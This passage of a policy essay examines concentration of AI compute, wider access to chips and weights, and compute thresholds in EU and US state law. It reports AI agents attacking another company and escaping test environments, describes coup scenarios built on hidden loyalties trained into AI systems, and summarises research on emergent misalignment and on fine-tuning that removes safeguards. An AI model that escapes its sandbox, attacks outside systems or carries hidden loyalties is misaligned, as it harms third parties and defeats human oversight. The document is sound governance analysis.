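That is only partly reassuring, because hundreds of agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, to pass a test, and their modest goal did not reduce the harm to it. More chips also mean more agents to monitor. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The team of three spent six days at OpenAI, its data did not include all of the activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that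 nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes it.

Seizure of power is the danger most closely tied to concentrated compute, and the one with the least direct evidence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle.

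The report describes three ways that could happen. A head of state could fill the armed forces and government with AI systems that obey only the head of state. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army or government later adopts. Or a small group could have exclusive use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or weapons design. Computing power matters most in the third case, because a few people who could run millions of copies of such an AI would have a larger expert staff than any government.

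An obvious objection is that AI companies have no armies, and that working out how to seize a capital is much easier than seizing it. Hacking and persuasion might partly make up for the lack of an army, but nobody knows how much. The plotters would also have to trust the AI to hand over the power it had won, with few people left who could check its work. That may deter some of them. If they went ahead and the AI kept the power, the result would be a loss of human control over AI instead of a coup.

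### Getting there first, or unseen

The compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls so quickly that no lead based on chips alone lasts forever. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 took 5 × 10^21 FLOP to train. At the reduced requirement, matching it would take about five hours on a single H100, which costs $15 at the market rate.

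A factor of 700 in seven years is about 2.55 a year. If that rate held for the most capable models, an actor with less compute could work out how long it would take to reach the leader's present level through better methods alone:

years of delay = log(leader's compute ÷ own compute) ÷ log(2.55)

The delay is about two and a half years with a tenth of the leader's compute, and nearly five years with a hundredth. These figures are only a rough guide, because methods that help at GPT-2's size may help more or less with very large models. Still, they suggest that if AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of capability, a large share of compute gives its holder a head start of a few years, and many others will reach the same level later.

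In practice, followers catch up faster through distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a strong model's answers. Somebody else has already paid for the expensive part, finding out what good answers look like. The Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation with its own R1 model in January 2025, with about 800,000 examples. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than the same model after large-scale reinforcement learning. If the average example ran to 5,000 tokens, one pass through the data would take about 530 H100-hours, or $1,600.

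Copying helps explain why the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. Developers who are behind can narrow the gap further by using more compute on each answer. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which outperformed Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

These objections to the claim that hoarding computing power wins the race are serious, but they have limits. The leader can run the same more efficient methods on more chips, and can also use more computing power for each answer. Distillation requires collecting the stronger model's answers, which nobody else can do if the leader keeps the model for internal use.

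A large reserve of chips would also make the most difference when a model becomes good enough to do research by itself. The leader could start millions of copies that same week, while a rival that needed a new data centre would wait years. Until then, the leader could use the chips for other work. OpenAI, for example, could in principle move much of the compute that serves its customers to research.

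Such a project would be hard to hide if it matched the scale of GPT-6 Astra's training. Doing that in three months would take 300,000 H100s, which would draw about 420 megawatts including cooling, as much as a medium-sized power station produces, and satellites can see the buildings. A run of 10^26 FLOP, which seems to be enough for a very capable model, would need only a tenth of that power and could be hidden fairly easily among a large provider's other work.

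Outsiders cannot see what a company is computing. A satellite image looks the same whether the company is using its chips to answer customers' questions or to train its next model. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first, and that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal research or do not specify which measurements to report. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was one that OpenAI had not released, so anyone who judged the company's abilities by its products would have underestimated them.

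A company or government with a large share of the chips could probably build dangerous AI first, though only by a small margin unless progress speeds up. It could keep what it had built secret for months, even though it could not easily hide that it owns the chips.

### Who could still stop the holder

A developer that hoarded computing power would face a lot of opposition. At the end of 2025, no developer used more than about 11% of the world's AI compute, so several rivals would have models almost as strong and good reasons to watch it closely. Many developers rent their chips from companies that can take them back. Employees can refuse to help or warn the public. Governments can send inspectors and, if necessary, the police.

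All of this takes time, and an intelligence explosion would leave less of it. Suppose a rival is six months behind when the leader's research becomes ten times faster. Three months later, the leader has made 30 months of progress at the old pace and the rival has made three, so the gap has grown to 33 months. By then, the rival's model might be of little use against the leader's, and lawmakers would probably not have finished responding.

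No such acceleration has happened yet, and Cunningham's estimate suggests that the conditions for it do not exist today. Training time would also limit it, because large training runs can take three months or more and faster thinking does not shorten them. Chan and colleagues mention possible ways around this, such as repeatedly improving a model after its main training, but do not know how much these could help.

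The OpenAI incident accidentally tested the existing checks, with mixed results. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, tightened its security and invited outside investigators. California has since sued the company, alleging that its agents escaped from test environments in at least 80 incidents. In the lawsuit, which EconoTimes mentions, the state asks a court to require safeguards. However, a harmful project would not invite investigators, and the lawsuit came four months after the attack.

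Even an effective restriction may not reduce the total amount of computing. On 7 August OpenAI tightened the rules for its Astra model after signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. This was legitimate research, but a holder of computing power with something to hide could respond to a limit on one model in the same way.

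Some people inside the companies do not think the present checks are enough. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. His view carries some weight because his employer would have to obey such rules, although established companies can often afford regulation more easily than newcomers.

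### Four possible holders

The argument fits a leading AI company best. It has the chips, the researchers and the strongest models, and it can use new systems internally before anyone outside knows about them. The weakest premise in this case is that others could not stop the company. Rivals are close behind, it depends on revenue from customers, and its government can interfere. Anthropic, for example, also depends on suppliers such as SpaceX for its chips. These checks look adequate at the current pace of research but would look much less adequate at ten times that pace.

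Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own enormous numbers of chips but have promised much of their capacity to customers. When the argument is applied to cloud providers, its weakest premise is that a provider's share of computing power would let it reach dangerous AI first. The provider would have to take chips back from its customers, who would notice at once, and would still need a research team as good as theirs. Google is an exception because it has both a cloud business and a leading AI laboratory. It should count as a leading AI company, and no outside provider could switch off its machines.

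Most states, Britain included, have too few chips to be the first to develop a new AI capability. The United States and China could try to take over clusters on their own territory. Even for them, the weakest premise of the argument is that they could get there first or unnoticed, because a government would need the companies' engineers, and millions of customers would notice if their services suddenly slowed down. A state might do better to take a company's finished model and add some of the large amount of classified data that governments hold. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

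A state with such a system would be the hardest of the four to stop, because it commands the army and police and can change the laws that would restrain it. In a democracy, courts and voters might still restrain it. Other states could also try to stop it, and Chan and colleagues warn that rivals who expected to fall behind might threaten or carry out a pre-emptive attack.

A small private group cannot hoard compute on this scale. With $10 million, it could rent about 3.4 million H100-hours, enough for 5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is about twice the estimated training compute for GPT-3.5, but only half a percent of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The premise about getting there first therefore fails for such a group, but it could still do harm with someone else's model. Goemans and colleagues cite groups with few resources that built effective hacking systems around existing models,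 and instructions for building such systems spread freely once someone has worked them out. A limit on large holdings of chips would not stop a group that can download an open-weight model and rent a single server to run it.

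## Whether wider access lowers or raises the danger

If a few companies with most of the chips could become dangerous, one remedy would be to give many more people access to chips. Outsiders could then check companies' claims about their models and study safety problems that companies neglect, and the leading companies would have a smaller lead. Opponents answer that some new users will be careless or malicious, and that a single one may be enough to cause a disaster. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "access" can mean four things.

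### Four kinds of access

Access to chips lets a researcher train and run models. Access to a finished model lets someone query it under rules that the provider sets and can change. Anyone who has a model's weights (its trained parameters) can copy the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. People can have a say in decisions, such as whether a company should release a model, without access to computing power.

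Seger, Ovadya and colleagues make a similar division in *Democratising AI* (2023). They distinguish wider use of AI, wider participation in its development (which includes access to both chips and shared weights), wider distribution of its profits, and wider influence over decisions about it. They give influence over decisions priority, because a public with a say might choose to restrict access, as it does with some medicines. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) likewise reserves "democratic" for collective decisions, and notes that people in AI often use "democratization" to mean simply making AI open and accessible.

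Arguments for wider access are mostly about giving researchers chips and model weights and giving the public a say, while arguments against it are mostly about very capable models that strangers could use without supervision. A person can consistently accept both, for example by supporting larger university clusters while opposing the release of the strongest models' weights.

### What outsiders have found

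In 2025 a research team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The model then sometimes gave violent and power-seeking answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what an AI's developers intended. The team's main result, that the model misbehaved 20% of the time, came from eight questions the team had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

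At the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026). They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models showed it in both training attempts. They also saved copies of the open models during training and found that most had learned the task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early would have prevented five of the seven cases of misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

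The pair could not do this with GPT-4o, because OpenAI doesn't give customers copies of a model from partway through training. They therefore learned more from having the weights than from access to a finished model. Training took only 43 steps per model, so the main hardware requirement was memory. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, slightly more than a server with eight H100s can hold.

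Researchers can answer other questions only by training models from scratch. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. They trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. For some versions, they added documents describing AI systems behaving well or badly, which made up about 1% of the total. They then gave each version thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful choice.

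The ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Training on extra documents about bad behaviour raised this to 51%, while training on extra documents about good behaviour cut it to 9%. Much of the improvement remained after later training, but scores on tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points. Each training run took about 20,000 H100-hours, worth $59,000 at the November market rate, and the team had free access to Isambard in Bristol. The team trained each version only once, and multiple-choice answers may not predict how a model would act. A company could have afforded this experiment many times over, but the team published its models and data, so others can check the result.

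Anyone with a model's weights can usually undo its safeguards with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, a problem that matters less to companies that keep their weights private. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, removed text related to biological threats before training. The resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text and did about as well as before on unrelated tests. Each training run took 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and filtering added less than 1%. CoreWeave donated GPUs for developing the filters, and the team used Isambard to test attacks on the models.

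### Why more actors could mean more danger

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines, for example, that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Hardly anyone would want to, but the few who did could destroy hundreds of cities.

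Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop every small group, countries cannot reliably cooperate on the most serious problems, and people have very diverse motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

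Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. If AI were like his hypothetical nuclear bomb that is easy to make, safety would depend on the most malicious person with access. But he also describes a world in which a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do so, which is closer to the worry about concentrated computing power. His argument therefore favours neither concentration nor wider access in general.

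It also suggests that partial restrictions achieve little against a technology this destructive. Nobody knows how few attackers would be enough, so Bostrom finds it plausible that halving the number of people with such motives would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%. Keeping half of them away from chips should have a similarly small effect.

More actors can be dangerous even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone:

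chance that somebody acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here N is the number of actors and p is the chance that a given actor wrongly judges a harmful project to be beneficial. In the main example, the project's true value is −1 and each actor's estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor goes ahead 16% of the time, but with four actors the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

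The table applies the same assumptions to five actors, and adds a beneficial project with a value of +1.

| Who decides | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One actor | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | over 99.9% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five, each with a veto | under 0.1% | 42% |

The harmful project becomes more likely as more people are able to act alone. If they vote instead, adding people makes it less likely than it would be with a single decision-maker. Giving everyone a veto would block most beneficial projects. Researchers read the same papers and share the same blind spots, so their errors are not independent. This makes voting less useful, and acting alone less dangerous, than the table suggests.

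A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act without others' consent. Bostrom and colleagues had already acknowledged that mavericks and whistleblowers are often right, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. They suspect that people remember such successes better than the failures. They also suggest that scholars in earlier centuries deferred too much to authority, so a bias towards acting alone may have helped then even if it could do harm now.

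The unilateralist's curse applies only when one actor can produce the effect alone, as when someone publishes a dangerous discovery. A group that trains a small model and keeps it on a university server does not meet this condition.

### A small model trained to misbehave

A typical example is *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026), from Lahore University of Management Sciences. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of a downloadable model with 3 billion parameters, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. Between 27 and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

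They then looked for the cause among the model's attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. In each copy, they replaced the outputs of five heads with the original model's. Misaligned answers fell from 51% to 13% in the financial copy, from 42% to 11% in the sports copy and from 39% to 23% in the medical copy. Three of the five heads were the same in all three copies, which suggests that different kinds of bad training partly work through the same components. This is an early result, since the test used only nine prompts and one type of model.

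Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which seems hard to reconcile with these results. The most likely explanation is the training data. Their main experiment used flawed code, and other studies they cite found stronger effects from medical data.

The longest of the Lahore runs used about 6,400 examples of at most 2,048 tokens each. By the parameter formula, that is no more than 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP, which would take about ten minutes on one H100 and cost 50 cents. The harmful advice came from data that other researchers had already published, and anyone can download the original model. Refusing the university a larger allocation would not have made the experiment harder for somebody with bad intentions.

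Publishing the method may carry more risk. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that training a model to be consistent can strengthen some bad habits, such as flattery, and warns that someone could do this deliberately. The paper defends publication by arguing that leading developers have probably seen the effect already, so withholding the finding would mainly keep it from outside auditors. This is a reasonable guess about what developers have seen, but outsiders can't verify it.

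### Research on hazardous biology

A group that studies how viruses spread already has dangerous knowledge, and perhaps dangerous samples, before it applies for computing time. Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some laboratories. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Such measures work best while a technique still needs rare skills and equipment.

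Extra computing power could add to the danger if the group trains a model that lets less skilled people do what only specialists could do before. But the group would also need suitable data, which can cost far more than the chips. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of biology text, which takes about nine hours on one H100, or $25 at the market rate. The collection of questions and papers behind these tests covers only fairly harmless topics, yet it had cost another team more than $200,000 to create.

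Seger and colleagues point out that people can easily repurpose an AI drug discovery tool to find toxins, while few people outside pharmaceutical research would benefit from using it. A designated group could run the tool and share the resulting medicines. The argument against wider access is strongest in cases like this, though it applies more to the finished model and its training data than to the chips.

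Biologists have also shown that researchers can give up the right to act alone. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until a February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, which led to broad agreement on safety guidelines.

### A release of open weights

Releasing a model's weights closely fits the unilateralist's curse, because one developer can do it alone and nobody can recall the copies. Restricting who gets the weights may not work for long. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers and others it approved case by case, and they leaked online about a week later.

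Releasing a model's weights lets people do much more with the chips they already have, though it adds no new chips. Anyone who downloads the weights also benefits from the developer's training run. Each of the three Lahore training runs cost at most 50 cents because Alibaba had already paid to pretrain Qwen, the model they started from. An attacker saves money in the same way, and university computing allocations make little difference to someone who can rent a server.

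Filtering the training data could make a released model safer, but O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. None of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined supplying such information with fine-tuning. Filtering is also less useful against bad behaviour that doesn't depend on specialised knowledge, such as abusive language.

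Withholding weights also hinders research, since all the studies described here used open-weight models or published new ones. A reasonable compromise would be to release models that are strong enough for research but add little to what attackers can already do. O'Brien's team did roughly this, publishing models weaker than others of similar size and withholding the text it had filtered out. A company that competes for users has little reason to hold back its best model.

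### Can a small allocation make a difference?

All of this academic work uses a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train a frontier model. The last row of the table shows the largest award from Britain's AI Research Resource.

| Use of compute | FLOP | Cost at the market rate | Share of GPT-6 Astra's estimated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training one of the Lahore models | up to 2.4 × 10^17 | $0.50 | 1 in 4 billion |
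| Longest attack on a filtered model | 1.2 × 10^19 | $25 | 1 in 76 million |
| Pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model | 3.1 × 10^22 | about $60,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Largest British award | 2 × 10^24 | $4.1 million | 1 in 470 |

One could conclude from these numbers that academic allocations are harmless, but also useless as a counterweight to a company with a million chips. Supporters of wider access can accept that the allocations are harmless and still argue that they are not entirely useless, because an experiment can affect what a company does without matching its scale. For example, any developer could add documents about well-behaved AI to its training data, and a regulator could ask why it hadn't.

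But experiments on small models can mislead researchers about large ones. A group that repeated the flawed-code experiment only on models below 200 billion parameters would have found no consistent effect and might have dismissed a real problem. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are well behind the frontier and cannot carry out the long, complicated tasks in which serious misbehaviour would matter most. Some safety research therefore needs either much larger allocations or permission to study a company's own models.

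Those who fear wider access can reply that a small allocation will be able to do more each year. If improvement continues at the rate estimated for GPT-2, a factor of 2.55 a year, the largest British award could match GPT-6 Astra's present performance in about six and a half years, and the 6.9-billion-parameter run would need 11 years. These are rough extrapolations. The same progress would also help everyone else with chips, including people who never apply to a public programme, so refusing university allocations would delay researchers more than attackers.

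Extra chips may also change less than either side expects. In the 2022 survey by Gelles and colleagues, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52% rated large amounts of compute that highly. Over the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute. People with harmful aims presumably need skill and data as well.

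None of these allocations would let a university stop a company that had built something dangerous. Giving outsiders a say in the company's decisions could do more. Seger and colleagues describe assemblies of randomly selected citizens who hear from experts before they decide, and report that Meta ran national and transnational pilots before expanding the process almost worldwide. But a company that sets up an assembly voluntarily can later ignore it, so outsiders can rely on having a say only if the law guarantees it.

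## Why regulators count computing power and where they set thresholds

A law that gives outsiders rights over an AI company has to define which companies and models it covers. A model's abilities are a difficult basis for this, because nobody knows them until training is over, and experts often disagree about them even then. But a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take, because it has to arrange the chips beforehand. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have therefore adopted compute thresholds, amounts of computation above which legal duties apply.

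### Why chips are easier to regulate than algorithms

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and skilled people a developer also needs, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies supply it.

Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had capacities above 100 megawatts in 2023. The argument is weaker for smaller projects that still cross a legal threshold. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, needs about 3,200 H100s for three months. Including cooling, they would draw about 4.5 megawatts, which is normal for a data centre.

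Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging the network. A published algorithm is harder to restrict because anyone can copy it for almost nothing. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method.

Officials can also count chips and look up their speed, whereas there is no agreed unit for measuring talent. The total computing power used in a training run is harder to establish, and outside estimates have wide error margins, but the developer has the logs. Finally, nearly all advanced chips depend on TSMC and ASML, and new suppliers would need many years and billions of dollars to replace them. A government with influence over either company can affect almost the whole supply.

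Regulating training is justified only if it isn't enough to regulate how people use finished models, as the law does with most products. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why it isn't enough. First, a copy of a model runs on so few chips that officials could never find every copy, especially after a theft or a release of the weights. Second, some harms don't depend on how widely the model is used. A single user could design a pathogen with it, and a model that a company runs only internally could escape the company's control.

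The paper describes three ways governments could use compute. The first is visibility, or knowing who is building what, for example by requiring developers to report large training runs. The second is allocation, or steering compute towards useful work, as Britain does when it gives researchers time on Isambard-AI. The third is enforcement, or using chips to stop people from breaking rules. A government could, for instance, limit how many chips can be connected, or require several parties to consent before a risky run starts. The paper's authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable, and they warn that badly designed ones could invade people's privacy and concentrate power further.

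### The thresholds in force

Nearly all the existing thresholds serve visibility. Crossing one obliges a developer to assess, publish or report something, but doesn't stop the training run.

| Rule | Training FLOP | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Publish a report with each new model, report incidents within 15 days |
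| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Signed in July 2026 | Similar duties, plus a yearly outside audit |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Report training runs to the federal government |

In the European Union, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its developer can show otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic have relied on developers' own figures for training compute. (How anyone could check them is a question for the section on technical monitoring.)

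California's SB 53 defines anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations as a "frontier developer". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Frontier developers whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. This addresses part of the secrecy problem described earlier.

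New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amended version that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must also register, and they may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. With this rule, New York comes closest of the three states to requiring permission. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration had opened by mid-November. The fines are small for companies of this size. The bill text published by the New York State Senate (2026) caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, about half a percent of the price of renting enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

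Illinois was the first state to require independent third-party audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations to American policy. It set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a specialised model may be dangerous even when small. It also covered computing clusters with fast internal networks that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision but about 50,000 at 8-bit, so which clusters the order covered depended on the precision used to measure them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

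In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three congressional proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring approval for every advanced model. None of these proposals is law, so the only training thresholds that bind developers within the United States are those set by states. None would override stronger state laws, a marked change from June, when Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft that would have displaced them.

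### A much lower cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. In November 2025 it published a draft international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American states' threshold. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and accept monitoring. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

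Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at that limit. A university that bought a third server would have to place the cluster under monitoring, even if its researchers only studied protein folding. The University of Florida, with 1,552 GPUs, would be far over the limit. Sastry and colleagues instead recommend leaving small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing out of any controls.

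There is a reason for MIRI's figure, however. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. A cluster at the limit therefore couldn't break the ban within a useful time, so inspectors could ignore it. A higher limit would mean fewer universities to inspect but more places to hide a prohibited run.

### Which academic work each limit reaches

Isambard-AI has 5,448 GH200 chips, each with a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, the whole machine performs

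5,448 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At that rate, it would take about 54 days to reach the European threshold and about 540 days to reach the American one. The table gives the same calculation for the other limits and the cost of renting H100s at the November market rate. The 10^23 threshold comes from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, where it serves as a rough test of whether a model is "general-purpose."

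| Training FLOP | Rule | H100-hours | Cost | All of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft, monitoring | 7,000 | $21,000 | 77 minutes |
| 10^23 | EU, general-purpose model | 70,000 | $210,000 | 13 hours |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft, prohibition | 700,000 | $2.1 million | 5 days |
| 10^25 | EU, systemic risk | 7 million | $21 million | 54 days |
| 10^26 | California, New York, Illinois | 70 million | $210 million | 540 days |

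The academic projects described so far all fall far short of both the American and European thresholds. OLMo 2 32B took about an eighth of the computing power set by the European threshold, and the largest British award would provide a fifth. To cross the European threshold, one project would need nearly all of the 8 million hours that Britain set aside for its entire AI Open Access call.

This may not last if Britain's planned twentyfold expansion goes ahead. A project with exclusive use of twenty Isambards could pass 10^25 FLOP in under three days and 10^26 in less than a month. No project is likely to get that much, but an international team with a tenth of such a system could cross the European threshold in four weeks.

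The lower European threshold already affects some non-profit and academic developers. OLMo 2 32B and Marin's 8-billion-parameter model each took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. The AI Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, but a group that releases its model for general use may lose that exemption. It would then need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, although open-weight developers are exempt from most of the other paperwork. This is a modest burden for projects that already publish their data.

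MIRI's draft would change academic research far more. It would have made training OLMo 2 32B illegal. Marin's 8-billion-parameter run could have gone ahead under monitoring, as could the biology-filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, which took 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP each. The 7-billion-parameter run costed earlier, at 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP, would need no declaration, and neither would ordinary fine-tuning, such as the ten-minute runs in Lahore.

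When researchers fine-tune somebody else's large model, SB 53 apparently doesn't count the model's original training compute as theirs, because it defines a frontier developer as a person who has personally used, or intends to use, the required amount. The European guidelines treat a group that modifies a model as its developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, over six times the largest British award.

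New York exempts Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. California's law has no such exemption, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This makes no practical difference at present, but a large research university that trained a model above the threshold could face the same duties as OpenAI, because such universities take in well over $500 million a year, mostly from sources unrelated to AI. A start-up with billions in investment and no sales would be in the lighter tier.

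### Better algorithms lower the bar

The oldest objection to thresholds is that a number written into law goes out of date. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics raised this objection to SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They feared that a fixed threshold would eventually cover routine work while missing smaller models that had become dangerous through more efficient training.

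Both halves of that prediction look reasonable. At the rate of improvement estimated for GPT-2, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP to train today would need only 10^25 in two and a half years. A developer could then build it without triggering any duties under the American state laws. The largest training runs also keep growing, and Ansari cites a doubling time of about six months. At that rate, runs above the European threshold would go from exceptional to ordinary within a few years. GPT-4 had already passed that threshold in 2023.

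The state laws may already fail to cover important models. If McCandlish is right that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, those models do not count as "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic would still need a safety framework if one of its models were above the threshold, but the framework would not have to cover the others. This is the strongest evidence against relying on the threshold alone, because it concerns a leading developer rather than a hypothetical newcomer.

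### Gains that a training count leaves out

Another objection is that developers can improve a model while adding little or nothing to the compute count. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites Pistillo and Villalobos for four ways around a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an already trained model, and spending more compute on each answer.

SB 53 partly closes the first route by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The original RAISE Act also covered distilled models, but the final version doesn't, according to MultiState. This spares academics and small companies that distil a model for cheap everyday use, but it also leaves out any distilled model that keeps most of a frontier model's abilities.

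None of the threshold regimes Ansari compares counts extra compute used at inference. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might require only 10^24 in another that tries many answers or reasons for longer. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini after researchers had it combine many attempts at each problem. By the parameter formula, a developer would have to train a model of that size on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach even the European threshold.

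Whoever runs the model has to pay for the extra compute with every answer, so it is poor value for a company with a billion users. It suits someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as an attacker looking for one flaw in a bank's software.

Tools have a similar effect. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. The tools did not increase the model's training compute. Sara Hooker, whose criticism Ansari summarises, concludes that the relationship between training compute and risk is too unstable to base regulation on.

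### Filters, revisions and limits on companies

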